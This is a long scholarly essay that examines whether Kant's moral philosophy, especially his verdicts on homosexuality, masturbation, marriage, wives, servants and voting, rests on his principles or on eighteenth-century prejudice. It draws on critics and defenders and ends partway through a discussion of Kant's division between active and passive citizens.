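# Kant's ethics and its critics: was his moral reasoning limited by the prejudices of his culture?

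## How Kant derives duties from reason, and what he is accused of

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) was a German philosopher from Königsberg, in East Prussia, who held that morality rests on reason alone. He thought a moral duty binds every rational being, whatever it wants and wherever it lives. Kant also thought that women should not vote, that Africans were lazy by nature and that homosexuality was a vice too shameful to name. He argued that some of these opinions followed from his moral philosophy. Critics therefore accuse him of presenting the prejudices of eighteenth-century Prussia as commands of reason.

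Kant set out most of his moral philosophy in three books. In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he tries only to find the supreme principle of morality and to establish that it holds, leaving the detailed list of duties to a later work. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he returns to the principle and asks what a person who follows it may hope for. He argues that the highest good is complete virtue joined to complete happiness, and that because this life does not reliably supply either, reason has to assume God and immortality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains. He gave the list of duties in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), which the 1996 Cambridge edition presents as his major work of applied moral philosophy. According to Allen Wood (2012), in *The metaphysics of morals (1797)*, its first part, the Doctrine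 of Right, on the rights that people may enforce against one another, probably appeared in January 1797, and its second, the Doctrine of Virtue, on the duties that people must hold themselves to, followed in August. Most of the disputed verdicts come from this book. Scholars cite all of Kant's works by volume and page of the standard German edition, the Academy edition, so 6:277 means page 277 of volume six.

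### From duty to a test for maxims

Kant starts from judgements that he expects any reader to share. In one example, a shopkeeper charges everyone the same fixed price, so that a child pays no more than an adult. His customers get honest service, but this does not show that he acts out of honesty, because honesty is also profitable in a busy trade. Kant says such a man acts in conformity with duty but not from duty. To act from duty is to do something because the moral law requires it, and Kant defines duty as "the necessity of an action from respect for the law".

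Most commands depend on a condition, such as "If you want people to go on lending to you, pay them back." Kant calls these hypothetical imperatives, and they stop applying once you give up the aim. Moral commands still apply, so they must be categorical, meaning that they bind you whatever you want. Kant thinks he can work out what a categorical imperative requires from this idea alone. A hypothetical imperative gets its content from its condition, so you can't tell what it requires until you know the condition. Since a categorical imperative has no condition, no particular goal can supply its content, and all that remains is the requirement that a person's principle of action be fit to serve as a law for everyone.

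Kant calls a person's principle of action a "maxim". Fully stated, a maxim specifies what someone does, in what circumstances and for what end. The categorical imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle, is to act only on a maxim that you "can at the same time will" as a universal law (4:421). His second wording, which makes the thought experiment easier to carry out, is to act as if your maxim were about to become a law of nature through your own will. Critics have long objected that this universal-law test has no content until custom supplies it.

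Kant's recurring example is a man who needs money. He can borrow it only if he promises to repay it by a fixed date, and he knows that he will never be able to. His maxim is roughly this: when I believe I am short of money, I will borrow some and promise to pay it back, although I know that I won't. If this maxim were a law of nature, everyone who felt hard up would make such promises, and everyone would know it. Kant says lenders would laugh at the words. Nobody could get money by promising to repay it, because nobody would take the words for a promise. The man's scheme requires a world in which people believe promises, but his maxim, as a law, would produce a world in which they don't, so the two are incompatible.

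Kant condemns the liar because he can will his own lie but cannot will a universal law of lying. The liar wants the rule against lying to stay in force for everybody else, Kant says, and makes one exception for himself. Kant distinguishes this objection from a warning about consequences. A liar may lose his good name, which is a prudential reason for keeping promises, but a clever liar might come out ahead and his lie would still be impermissible.

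The false promise fails because one cannot even conceive of its maxim as a universal law without contradiction. Other maxims can be conceived as universal laws but not willed as such. Kant imagines a prosperous man who sees others struggling and resolves to take nothing from them and give them nothing. Kant grants that the human race could carry on under such a law, and perhaps better than it does now, when people chatter about sympathy and cheat each other wherever they can. But the man cannot will the law, since he may someday need help himself and would have robbed himself of any hope of it. Kant ties these two failures to two kinds of duty (4:424). A maxim that cannot be conceived as a universal law violates a strict duty, which allows no exceptions to suit one's inclinations, while one that can be conceived but not willed violates a wide duty, which leaves a person some room to decide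 how much to do and for whom.

### Persons as ends

Kant restates his principle in several formulas and insists that they are versions of one law. The most important one for the disputed verdicts starts from the worth of persons. Kant holds that things have a price, meaning that something else can take their place, while persons have dignity, a worth that admits of no equivalent. The humanity formula requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means" (4:429). "Humanity" here stands for rational nature, the capacity to set ends and reason about them, so the formula is supposed to cover any rational being. The word "merely" leaves room for using people as means in some cases. A traveller who uses a coachman to reach the next town does him no wrong, provided that the coachman has agreed to the journey and gets his fare.

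The lender in the false-promise example has not agreed to this treatment, because he thinks he is making a loan that the borrower will repay. Kant argues that the lender cannot possibly agree to being treated this way or share the borrower's purpose. The trick works only while the lender does not know about it. The universal-law test condemns the false promise because the liar's maxim would destroy the practice it depends on if everyone adopted it, while the humanity formula condemns it because the liar wrongs a particular person by deceiving him.

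When Kant set out specific duties in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he relied much more on the humanity formula. By Wood's count, in a note to his translation of the *Groundwork*, Kant bases only one of the book's ethical duties, the duty to help others, on the universal-law test and derives the other fifteen from humanity as an end in itself. Promise-keeping, a central example in the *Groundwork* (1785), moves to the Doctrine of Right, where Kant denies that anyone can prove, or needs to prove, that people ought to keep their promises. The shift bears on the accusation against him because whether an act degrades the humanity in a person is a looser question than whether everyone could act on a given maxim, and it leaves more room for received ideas about what a human body or drive is for.

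A third formula concerns the source of the law. Kant argues that earlier philosophers took the law to come from outside the will, and so had to find some interest, such as a reward or a threat, that would make people obey it. They could therefore show only that obedience served somebody's interest, not that it was a duty. Kant's answer is autonomy, the idea that a rational being is subject only to laws that it gives itself and that could hold for all rational beings. Whoever legislates in this sense legislates for everyone, so autonomy does not permit a private morality. It also seems to imply equality, because anyone who has reason shares in making the law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is central to Kant's ethics that self-governing reason gives each person equal worth and a claim to equal respect. Kant drew this conclusion himself in the Doctrine of Virtue, where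 he writes that a person can measure himself against every other member of the species and "esteem himself on a footing of equality with them". He also tells his readers not to become "the vassals of men", although the same book contains his verdicts on wives and servants.

### A pure principle and its application

Kant calls knowledge a priori when it does not rest on experience, as with the knowledge that seven and five make twelve. He holds that the moral principle must be entirely a priori, mainly because of the kind of necessity moral commands are supposed to have. His example is the command not to lie, which he says binds all rational beings, not only humans (4:389). Such a law cannot depend on human nature, let alone on how people in Königsberg behave. Observation cannot establish it, because people might have acted and felt differently. Nor can we learn morality by copying good examples,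 since we already need a moral standard to choose them. Kant writes that even the Jesus of the Gospels has to match our ideal of moral perfection before we can recognise him as holy.

Kant was arguing against the "popular philosophers" of the German Enlightenment. He thought their essays on morality mixed appeals to human nature, happiness, moral feeling and the fear of God without asking whether moral principles could come from such sources at all. He describes a morality assembled in this way as a bastard patched together from limbs of different ancestry, one that "looks similar to whatever anyone wants to see" (4:426). Kant's own critics think this description fits the morality he went on to produce.

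Yet he never claimed that one could reach particular duties while knowing nothing about human beings. In the same preface where he calls for a moral philosophy cleansed of everything empirical, he says that moral laws require a power of judgement "sharpened through experience", partly to tell where they apply. He says that morals has pure and applied branches, as logic and mathematics do, and that morality "needs anthropology", the study of human nature, "for its application to human beings" (4:412). By 1797 he had gone further and counted "principles of application", which he drew from the particular nature of human beings, as part of the metaphysics of morals itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a tension in the resulting book, The Metaphysics of Morals, because Kant meant it to rest on a priori principles, but many of its duties, and some of the arguments for them, rely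 on general facts that we know only from experience.

Kant's arguments in the *Groundwork* already depend heavily on such facts. The argument for helping others applies to beings who may one day need help, and a rational being that could never need anything might will universal indifference without contradicting itself. The argument against the false promise assumes that people who know cheating is widespread stop believing promises, and that there is a practice of lending on a promise for the borrower to abuse. These premises are true and everyone accepts them, but others nearby are of a different kind. Kant rejects suicide out of weariness with life on the ground that the purpose of self-love is to further life, so a nature in which the same feeling destroyed life would contradict itself. This argument appeals to a natural purpose, meaning what a drive, an organ or a difference between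 people is supposedly for. When Kant discusses the man who neglects his talents, he compares a world of such men to the South Sea Islanders, who in his telling let their gifts rust and live for idleness, amusement and procreation.

Both passages contain beliefs that a European of 1785 could hold without much thought, but only one of the arguments depends on such a belief. The argument for developing one's talents is no stronger or weaker without the islanders. This argument against suicide, however, fails without the claim about the purpose of self-love, and Kant would have to fall back on the humanity formula, as he does a few pages later. A reader who finds a prejudice in the text therefore still has to ask whether the conclusion depends on it.

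Applying a duty also takes judgement, and Kant has no rule for judgement. In Kant's account, as Ramsauer (2026) explains in *Kant's Casuistical Questions*, a wide duty such as beneficence leaves open how a maxim applies to a particular case. Judgement settles this by supplying a subordinate maxim, but one can then ask how that maxim applies (6:411). Kant calls this casuistry and denies that it is a science. He also attached eight sets of "casuistical questions" to his discussions of particular duties. One is whether a reader, asked by an author for an opinion of his book, may say what the author expects to hear, given that the author will take the slightest hesitation as an insult. Scholars still disagree about whether Kant thought such questions had answers. But Ramsauer stresses that Kant believed nobody needs moral philosophy to know right from wrong.

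That confidence is attractive, but it is also a weak point for the present question. In the *Groundwork*, Kant starts from common moral judgement and works back to the principle behind it, assuming that all sane adults who reflected properly would judge alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers now think he overestimated how far people agree. If they are right, custom could have shaped both the everyday judgements he starts from and the premises he later uses to apply the principle. Kant was alert to self-deception. He says that people have a propensity to argue against the strict laws of duty and to bend them towards their own wishes (4:405). He is warning there against laxity, and he says much less about the opposite mistake, in which someone takes an aversion or a familiar social arrangement for a strict law of duty. Most of the verdicts that trouble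 his readers today would be mistakes of this kind.

### The accusation

One of the bluntest statements of the case against him comes from the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Jerks, Zombie Robots, and Other Philosophical Misadventures*, a collection of reworked blog posts and popular essays. Schwitzgebel takes seven verdicts from *The Metaphysics of Morals* and expects his readers to find all of them odious:

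- The head of a household possesses his wife, children and servants in a way akin to the possession of things. If they run away he can demand them back, whatever made them run (6:278, 6:282–284).
- Homosexuality is an "unmentionable vice", and no qualification can save it from complete condemnation (6:277).
- Masturbation debases a man below the animals and is in some ways worse than suicide (6:425).
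- A child born outside marriage has entered the world outside the law, and so the commonwealth can ignore its killing (6:336).
- To sell or even give away a tooth for transplanting is to murder oneself in part (6:423), and Kant's lectures give a reason, which *Bodies, Persons, and Respect for Humanity* (2013) quotes: a man who sells his limbs "turns himself into a thing".
- Women and servants lack "civil personality" and should have no vote (6:314–315).
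- Subjects may never resist or overthrow the head of state, even one who abuses his power (6:319–320).

Schwitzgebel also cites Kant's racism, which is less evident in this book than in other writings, including a 1775 essay on the human races.

The list is a polemic. It gives Kant's conclusions with little of the reasoning behind them, so a reader cannot learn from it alone why he held these views or whether his principles committed him to them. Schwitzgebel does include some qualifications. For instance, he notes that Kant forbids the head of a household to use up its members like objects, but replies that this seems to make no difference to the right to have them back. The list also mixes different kinds of claims, since some of the seven concern what a person must not do with his own body, others concern what the state may enforce or whom it must protect, and the one on voting is about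 who counts as a full member of the state.

The usual reply is that Kant was a product of his time, like everyone else. Schwitzgebel partly accepts this. He says present-day ethicists may look just as foolish in two hundred years, but that not all philosophers age equally badly, and he finds a more lasting humaneness in the ancient Chinese thinker Zhuangzi and the sixteenth-century essayist Montaigne. He also suspects that if Kant could argue this badly here, there may be bad arguments hidden in the abstract parts of his work. The reply also helps Kant less than it would help most philosophers, because he said his principle did not depend on the opinions of any period. A writer who tries to describe the best moral opinion of his time loses little if that opinion turns out to be wrong. But if Kant's verdicts follow the customs of Prussia, then either they do not come from his principle or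 the principle is not what he said it was.

Kant's defenders can argue that his principle was sound but that he applied it using false beliefs about women or sex, so we can correct the beliefs and keep the principle. This may well be right in some cases. But used as a general policy, it would protect any principle from criticism, because defenders could blame every bad conclusion on the application and still credit the good ones to reason. Critics can be just as careless when they treat an ugly conclusion as proof that the principle is ugly, without checking whether the conclusion follows from it. Each argument therefore has to be examined separately.

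The question for each of Kant's verdicts, then, is where it came from. It may follow from the principle itself, so that anyone who accepts the universal-law test or the humanity formula must accept the verdict, whatever the facts. It may depend on a premise about facts or natural purposes, in which case it should be dropped if the premise is false. It may depend on an institution Kant took for granted, such as marriage or the household as Prussian law defined them, in which case it would change if the institution did. Or Kant may have already made up his mind and would have kept the verdict even if every argument for it had failed.

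## Sex: masturbation, homosexuality and marriage

Kant had two arguments about sex. One starts from the worry that sexual desire turns a person into a thing, and he concludes from it that only married people may have sex. The other starts from the purpose of the sexual drive, which he takes to be preserving the species, and he concludes from it that masturbation, sex between people of the same sex and sex with animals are among the worst things anyone can do. He often combines the two arguments, but one is much stronger than the other when they are considered separately.

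### Desire and the marriage contract

Kant's fullest argument about treating people as things, which philosophers now call objectification, is in lectures from 1775 to 1780 that survive in his students' notes. In the chapter *Duties towards the Body in Respect of Sexual Impulse*, from Louis Infield's translation of the *Lectures on Ethics* (1963), he points out that people use one another all the time. A man may use another's hands, his feet or "even all his powers", so long as the other consents. But someone who hires a porter wants the porter's work, while sexual desire is for the human being. Kant calls this desire an appetite and compares it to hunger for a steak. He contrasts it with "human love", which is goodwill and joy in another's happiness. He grants that the two can go together, but says that a man who feels only the appetite will throw the woman away afterwards like a sucked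 lemon. Such a man desires her because she is a woman and does not care about her humanity. Kant thinks that women desire men in the same way, so each dishonours the humanity of the other.

Kant asks when, if ever, sex is permissible. He says that philosophers generally answer by pointing to the harm it does to bodies and to the state. He rejects this test because anyone who avoided the harm could then do as he liked. He wants a condition that holds whatever the consequences, and he looks for it by considering each possible sexual arrangement.

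Kant begins with prostitution. He argues that a person cannot be his own property, because an owner is a person, property is a thing, and nothing can be both. He concludes that nobody is entitled to sell a tooth or hire out his body for another's pleasure.

Kant then turns to concubinage, by which he means an agreement between two people to have sex and nothing more. No money changes hands and both get what they want, and Kant admits that there appears to be nothing wrong with it. But he objects that a human being is a unity, so whoever enjoys a part of a person enjoys the whole. The agreement gives each partner rights only over a part of the other. Each therefore takes a whole person without having a right to the whole, which Kant considers treating the other as a thing.

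Only a right over the whole person would solve the problem, and one can decently acquire such a right only by granting the same right over oneself. Kant says this happens in marriage. If I give myself up to another as property but take the other as my property in return, I "win myself back". He repeats the argument in the Doctrine of Right, writing that in sex a human being "makes himself into a thing" and can recover his personality only if each partner acquires the other (6:278). Because the exchange has to be equal, Kant rules out polygamy, in which each wife would give all of herself and get only part of her husband in return. He also rejects morganatic marriage, in which a spouse of lower rank gets no share in the other's titles and estates (6:279). He nevertheless lets the husband command the wife.

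The weakest step is the one about unity. If using a part always meant using the whole, then hiring a porter's back would mean taking possession of the porter, yet Kant allows us to hire him. praefaktisch's *Kant and the "Cannibalism" of Sex* makes a similar objection: people who have sex exchange a service that involves their organs, as all workers do, and nobody loses an organ. Kant can answer only by returning to his claim that sexual desire is unlike every other interest we take in people. That is a psychological claim, and he offers little support for it beyond his comparison with a lemon. It is surely true of some sexual desire. But Kant concedes that desire can go together with love, and he never considers an unmarried couple who care about each other's happiness, because he defines concubinage as an arrangement for sex alone.

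It is also unclear why a contract should help. Kory Schaff (2001), in *Kant, Political Liberalism, and the Ethics of Same-Sex Relations*, observes that if sex reduces both partners to things, the reduction is already mutual, and each should get back what they gave without marrying. The legal category Kant invented for marriage, a right to a person that resembles a right to a thing, has also drawn criticism, and *What's So Special About Legalized Sex?* dismisses it as incoherent. Beever (2013), however, thinks in *Kant on the Law of Marriage* that Kant was right to focus on sex and that his picture of marriage is more romantic than readers suppose.

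Helga Varden offers a more useful defence. In *A Kantian Conception of Rightful Sexual Relations*, she argues that on Kant's theory of justice only a lack of consent can make sex legally wrong. On her account, marriage instead gives spouses lasting claims on each other's private lives, including where they live, what they own and whom they sleep with. If only one of them had such claims, the other would be a slave, even if he or she had agreed to it. The claims must therefore be reciprocal, and a court must be able to enforce them, because otherwise the stronger spouse would settle every dispute. This is more plausible than Kant's version, but it is a different argument, because it explains why people who merge their households need legal protection and no longer relies on marriage to make sex morally acceptable.

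Neither version of the argument gives a reason to treat two men or two women differently from a man and a woman. Two men can desire each other, risk making each other into things and grant each other equal rights over their whole persons. Kant usually has a premise for excluding other unions. He excludes polygamy because the exchange is unequal, and sex between parents and children because children owe their parents a respect that rules out equality. He has no comparable premise about two men. His definition of marriage specifies that the partners are of different sexes (6:277), but his argument that marriage is needed never uses this condition. Schaff concludes that, by Kant's own reasoning, a legally recognised same-sex union would debase nobody. Varden agrees, and says that Kant's distinction between natural and unnatural sex belongs on the "pile of unsustainable prejudicial attitudes"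 that philosophers have left behind.

### "Unnatural" sex

Kant therefore needs his other argument to condemn homosexuality in particular. In the lectures, he divides sexual wrongs into those that accord with nature, such as adultery and prostitution, and those against nature, which are masturbation, sex between people of the same sex and sex with animals. He says that humanity's end in sexuality is to preserve the species "without debasing the person". In Kant's view, adultery debases the person but may produce a child, while sex between two men debases the person and cannot produce one. He repeats the doctrine in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, saying that unnatural acts wrong the humanity in our own person and that no exception can save them "from being repudiated completely" (6:277).

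Alan Soble shows in *Kant and Sexual Perversion* (2003) that this scheme closely resembles one that the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas drew up. Aquinas counted four unnatural vices. Three of them are Kant's, and the fourth, which Kant never mentions, is sex between a man and a woman in a way that cannot lead to conception, such as oral sex. If Kant objected to the other three because they cannot produce children, he should have objected to this one too. The omission suggests that he took over a familiar list of vices and then looked for a reason to condemn them, though a professor lecturing to young men may have had other motives for leaving one out.

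In the Doctrine of Virtue, Kant devotes a section to masturbation without using the word (6:424–426). He begins by claiming that the natural purpose of love of life is to preserve the individual, and that of sexual love is to preserve the species. He then asks whether a person may use his sexual capacity for mere animal pleasure, without having that purpose in view. He replies that everyone who thinks of such a thing sees at once that it is contrary to morality "in its highest degree", and that people feel such aversion that they consider it indecent even to name the vice. Here Kant is only reporting what people feel, and exaggerating it. He seems to see that he needs more, because he goes on to admit that it is "not so easy to produce a rational proof" that unnatural sex violates a duty to oneself (6:425).

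Kant argues that the masturbator throws away his personality because he uses himself merely as a means to satisfy an animal impulse. But Kant finds that this does not explain why the offence is so grave, since he thinks it is in one respect worse than suicide. He compares the two acts by the attitude each expresses. Suicide, in his view, takes courage, which still leaves room for respect for the humanity in one's own person, whereas the masturbator surrenders feebly to an inclination and makes himself "a loathsome object".

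Scholars disagree about how much Kant concedes here. Lara Denis takes Kant to be acknowledging, in his remark about proof, that an act can be unnatural without being wrong. In *Sobre uma suposta incoerência entre a visão kantiana sobre homossexualidade* (2013), a paper on the supposed incoherence between Kant's views of homosexuality and autonomy, Cinara Nahra replies that Kant was worried only about proving the high degree of the offence. Kant's sentence covers both points, since he mentions the violation first and adds its degree in brackets. But Nahra is right that Kant believed he had proved the violation and was still struggling with its degree.

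Kant had not proved the violation either. Schaff points out that a man who drinks because he is thirsty also satisfies an animal impulse, and nobody thinks he has thrown away his personality. Kant is far more relaxed about food and drink in the next section (6:427–428). He condemns gluttony and drunkenness because they temporarily leave people unable to use their powers properly. He does not condemn eating for pleasure, and he wonders whether one might defend drinking to the edge of intoxication, because wine makes company talk more freely. By the same standard, as Soble says, he should have condemned only masturbation so excessive that it stupefies. If every use of oneself for pleasure were a violation, sex within marriage would also be one whenever the couple were not trying for a child.

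Kant noticed this last difficulty. In the "casuistical questions" at the end of the section on masturbation, he says that procreation is nature's end in sex and that one may not act contrary to it. He then asks whether a married couple may have sex without considering that end, as when the wife is pregnant, infertile through age or illness, or "feels no desire for intercourse". Would this not be as contrary to nature as unnatural lust? Or does reason perhaps permit something that is in itself forbidden, in order to prevent a worse offence? He also asks at what point strictness in such matters becomes pedantry (6:426). Soble recognises in the talk of a worse offence the old Christian idea that sex between spouses keeps them from adultery. He is also struck by the wife who feels no desire. Her lack of desire makes her no less able to conceive, so her case has nothing to do with nature's purpose.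 Kant does not raise the obvious problem that her husband may be using her merely as a means.

On Ramsauer's account, Kant used casuistical questions like these to show the difficulties people run into when they try to live morally, including the temptation to reason their way around a duty, and not to set problems with correct answers. Even so, Kant hesitates here over sex that cannot produce a child, whereas he had allowed no exceptions for sex between two men. In the Doctrine of Right, he had already decided that married couples need not intend to have children, because otherwise a marriage would dissolve itself as soon as they could have no more (6:277). An infertile couple and a same-sex couple stand in the same relation to the preservation of the species, but Kant gives only the infertile couple the benefit of the doubt.

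Elsewhere Kant was much less respectful of instinct. In the passage on masturbation, he complains that imagination creates desires contrary to nature's purpose. But in "Conjectural Beginning of Human History" (1786), an essay that retells the story of Adam and Eve, he describes how human beings used imagination to prolong a desire that in animals is brief and periodic. He treats the fig leaf as an early triumph of reason, because hiding the body gradually turned animal desire into love. Kant also told his students that no animal commits crimes against nature. Soble wonders what he would have made of bonobos, which are well known for non-reproductive sex.

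### Whether a natural purpose can create a duty

Kant's theory seems to forbid this line of reasoning. In the *Groundwork*, he says duty must not be derived from "the special characteristics of human nature" (4:425). Thomas Mertens, in *Sexual Desire and the Importance of Marriage in Kant's Philosophy of Law* (2014), argues that this statement cannot be maintained if one takes Kant's views on sexual desire seriously, because those views draw on both morality and nature.

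Kant's account of purposes creates a further obstacle. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he argues that we have to think of living things as if their parts had purposes, because we cannot make sense of an eye or a root otherwise. But he calls this idea "regulative", meaning that it guides our investigation and does not give us knowledge of what nature intends. Schaff objects that Kant cannot base an unconditional duty on a purpose that he says we only read into things. Paul Guyer, another Kant scholar, adds that if freedom has unconditional value, nature cannot set our goals for us. Denis argues more simply that respect for ourselves as rational beings often requires us to thwart nature's purposes. In *Sex and the Virtuous Kantian Agent*, she uses Kant's own principles to dispute his verdicts on masturbation and homosexual sex, and argues that a virtuous Kantian would regard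 her sexuality as a good thing.

Nahra thinks that these critics are wrong to remove natural purposes from Kant's ethics, because his argument depends on them. In the *Groundwork*, Kant argues that suicide out of self-love contradicts the purpose of self-love. On Nahra's reading, people who have homosexual sex for pleasure similarly use the sexual instinct against its own purpose. She adds that if everyone had had only homosexual sex, the species would have died out. The contradiction appears only if instincts have purposes, so she concludes that Kant's idea of autonomy must include natural purposes. Nahra does not share Kant's conclusion about homosexuality, but she thinks that it follows from his premises and that he was not a liberal, at least about sex.

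Her reconstruction shows that Kant needs the premise about purposes to reach his verdict, but it does less to show that he is entitled to use it. The point about extinction does not help, because universal celibacy would also end the species, and Kant did not think celibacy a crime against nature. He was himself celibate all his life, as far as anyone knows. A maxim also states the circumstances in which someone acts. If everyone adopted the maxim of having sex only with willing adults they are attracted to, there would still be plenty of children.

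Brecher argues in *Animal Desire and Rational Nature* that Kant's worry about objectification and his views on unnatural sex both come from one theory of sexuality as part of our animal nature. Many interpreters accept the worry and reject the views, but Brecher thinks anyone who wants a Kantian case for same-sex marriage must revise Kant more radically. The lectures partly support him, since Kant says there that sex is the only case in which a human being is "designed by nature" for another's enjoyment. But two arguments with a common origin need not depend on each other, and one can reject the claim that sex is for procreation while still worrying that people use each other during sex. Brecher does show that the worry, in the extreme form Kant gave it, rests on a questionable picture of desire.

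Elizondo's *Kantian Naturalism* gives the most careful defence of reasoning from natural purposes, but it does not support Kant's verdict. Elizondo argues that ethics needs some account of human nature, because a principle for all rational beings is too general to settle how humans should eat or speak. We should therefore ask how each human capacity serves the life of reason. Drinking oneself senseless is "unnatural" in this sense because it disables the drinker's reason, so the argument does not derive morals from biology alone. But the argument about procreation fails. Having children does not in itself make anyone reason better, and Kant derives the rule from nature when only reason has the authority to set it. Elizondo calls these objections decisive, and adds in a note that if some sexual acts support rational life, as innocent pleasures or as ways of being with other people, then the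 argument from natural purposes would recommend them.

Varden attempts something like the radical revision that Brecher asks for. In *Kant on Sex. Reconsidered*, she writes that Kant sometimes reads as if he were having "angry panic attacks in the middle of his texts". She rebuilds his view from his book on religion (1793), where he says that human beings have three predispositions to good: as animals with drives for survival, sex and company, as rational beings who set goals and want others to see us as equals, and as moral beings who can act from duty. Varden argues that good sexual love brings all three together, so that people can enjoy bodily affection without moralising about it and still take responsibility for how they treat each other. She keeps Kant's idea that imagination shapes desire, but drops his assumption that it must pair a man with a woman. She also suggests that masturbation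 troubled him because it is self-absorbed, since the desire is directed at nobody, though she thinks even this explanation is too simple. The suggestion is doubtful as history. When the philosopher Roger Scruton proposed a similar reading, Soble replied that Kant had nothing so psychologically sophisticated in mind. Her revision still has a philosophical advantage, because it replaces Kant's theory of desire rather than just deleting the verdicts that now embarrass his admirers.

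On every reading except Nahra's, then, the condemnation of homosexuality does not follow from Kant's principle. It depends on a premise about natural purposes, which he did not hold to when it counted against married couples. In the passage on masturbation, he also admitted that his verdict was difficult to prove but kept it anyway, which is one reason psychologists of moral judgement are interested in that passage.

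### Bentham on the same question

Around 1785, the year of the *Groundwork*, the English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham wrote a long essay on whether the law should punish sex between men. English courts could hang men for it. Bentham was a utilitarian, who judged acts and laws by the pleasure and pain they produce, and he wrote that he had tormented himself for years looking for a reason for such severity. He could find none "upon the principle of utility". The partners consent and enjoy themselves, so he could see no victim. Other writers had claimed that the practice makes men weak and reduces the population. Bentham answered that it had been common among the Greeks and Romans, who were strong soldiers, and that if reducing the population justified the penalty, monks would deserve a worse death because they have no children at all.

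Kant had rejected this approach in his lectures, complaining that if harm were the test, people who avoided harm could do as they pleased. Bentham accepted that consequence, though he had no special sympathy for the act, which he too called disgusting to those who think about it. "Be it so, but what is that to him?" he asked of the man who takes pleasure in it. He thought that destroying a man required "some better reason than mere dislike to his Taste". He also shared the mistaken medical belief of his time that masturbation seriously damaged health, and thought it did more damage than sex between men. Yet he saw no point in making it a crime, since people could always do it in secret.

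The comparison is not quite fair to Kant, because Bentham was asking what the state should punish, and the Doctrine of Virtue is about duties that nobody may enforce. But Kant also answered Bentham's question. In an appendix to the Doctrine of Right, he proposed castration as the penalty for "pederasty", his word for sex between men (6:363). He had less reason for this penalty than for a moral objection, because in his theory of justice, law protects each person's freedom against the choices of others.

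Utilitarianism does not guarantee the humane answer either. If enough people were disgusted, their distress might in principle outweigh the pleasure of a few, and Bentham had to argue that such antipathy should not settle the matter. Without the premise about procreation, the humanity formula would protect two consenting men more firmly, because under it a majority's feelings cannot justify treating a person worse. Still, Bentham's essay weakens the excuse that nobody in the 1780s could have thought otherwise. Saying so was risky enough that he never dared to publish it, and the full text appeared only in 1978.

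## Wives, servants and the right to vote

Kant's case for marriage requires husband and wife to give themselves to each other on equal terms. He also held that people are equal whether or not they marry. In the Doctrine of Right, he writes that human beings have only one innate right, freedom, which he defines as independence from other people's constraint, as far as this is compatible with everyone else's freedom under a universal law (6:237). This right includes equality, so others cannot bind me to more than I can bind them to in return, and it entitles me to be my own master. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, Kant thought people had a duty to enter a state governed by a social contract to realise and preserve this freedom.

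In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that every human being has an innate right to freedom, though scholars dispute whether he meant to include women. Yet in the same book he says that a wife must obey her husband, that a master can have a runaway servant brought back, and that neither wives nor servants may vote.

### The husband's command

Kant asks whether a law that says of the husband "he is to be your master", words that echo God's sentence on Eve in Luther's Bible, conflicts with the equality of the spouses. He answers that it does not, so long as the husband's dominance rests only on his "natural superiority" in promoting the common interest of the household (6:279). He seems to reason that husband and wife share one end, the good of their household, and can pursue it together only if one of them has the last word. That should be whoever is better at promoting this end, and Kant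 takes that to be the man. The German word for "master" in this passage is *Herr* (Kleingeld 2019, *On Dealing with Kant's Sexism and Racism*), the same word Kant uses when he says that everyone has an innate right to be his own master.

Kant describes the superiority he attributes to men in his *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), a book on human nature based on his lectures. He says that men are stronger and braver, and that when two people unite, one must be subordinate to the other. Kleingeld objects that this claim about subordination contradicts Kant's own account of a republic, whose citizens unite and remain free and equal. Strength and courage are also odd qualifications for managing a household, especially since Kant thinks wives are thriftier than their husbands. Even if most husbands were better managers than their wives, this would not justify the law Kant defends,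 which gives all husbands the final say regardless of ability.

Jurists of Kant's time justified the husband's authority differently. Gottfried Achenwall, whose textbook Kant used for his lectures on natural law, taught that spouses are equal by nature but that a wife can make her husband her overlord by contract, even a tacit one, according to Charlotte Sabourin's *Kant on Marriage* (2025). A tacit contract gives the wife little protection, but it at least makes her subordination depend on her consent. Kant instead based the husband's right to command on a claim about what women are like, so if that claim is false, his argument gives the husband no such right.

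Helga Varden (2015), in *Kant and Women*, reads Kant as permitting such a law only if women really are unable to take equal responsibility for the household's dealings with the outside world. Kant's sentence does contain an "if", but he treats the condition as already met for every couple and never says what a wife could do to show that it wasn't.

Under Kant's right to a person "akin to a right to a thing", a household's claim on someone also holds against outsiders. Suppose a servant leaves before his contract is up and a neighbour takes him in. Under an ordinary contract, the master could only complain that the servant had broken his word. Kant lets the master demand the servant back from the neighbour, even before anyone has looked into why the servant ran away (6:284). However, the contract cannot be for life, and the servant can give notice. Kant told his students that a servant must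 be an end as well as a means, and so "must also want it".

Kant gives either spouse the right to fetch back a partner who has left (6:278), though Schwitzgebel's list mentions only the head of the household. But this right was of little use to a wife. Kant says in the *Anthropology* that women of any age are immature in civil matters, and that a husband is his wife's natural guardian, who represents her in legal business (7:209). A wife who wanted a runaway husband returned would apparently have had to ask him to bring the case. The position of maids is even less clear. Kleingeld points out that Kant expressly includes female servants in the household, but never says whether a maid can enter or end her contract herself or needs the approval of a father or husband. Nor does he say when a guardian would be wrong to refuse approval.

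### Barbers, wig-makers and the vote

Kant divides citizens into active citizens, who vote, and passive citizens, whom the law protects but who have no part in making it. Active citizens must have a quality that translators usually call "independence". Luke Davies (2023), in *Kant on Civil Self-Sufficiency*, prefers "self-sufficiency", because Kant uses one German word for this quality and another for the independence that belongs to everyone's innate right. A footman who has freely agreed to take orders keeps his innate freedom but is not self-sufficient, because he depends on working under another private person's direction for his living (6:314). Kant admits that the notion of a passive citizen "seems to contradict the concept of a citizen as such", and offers examples to remove the difficulty.

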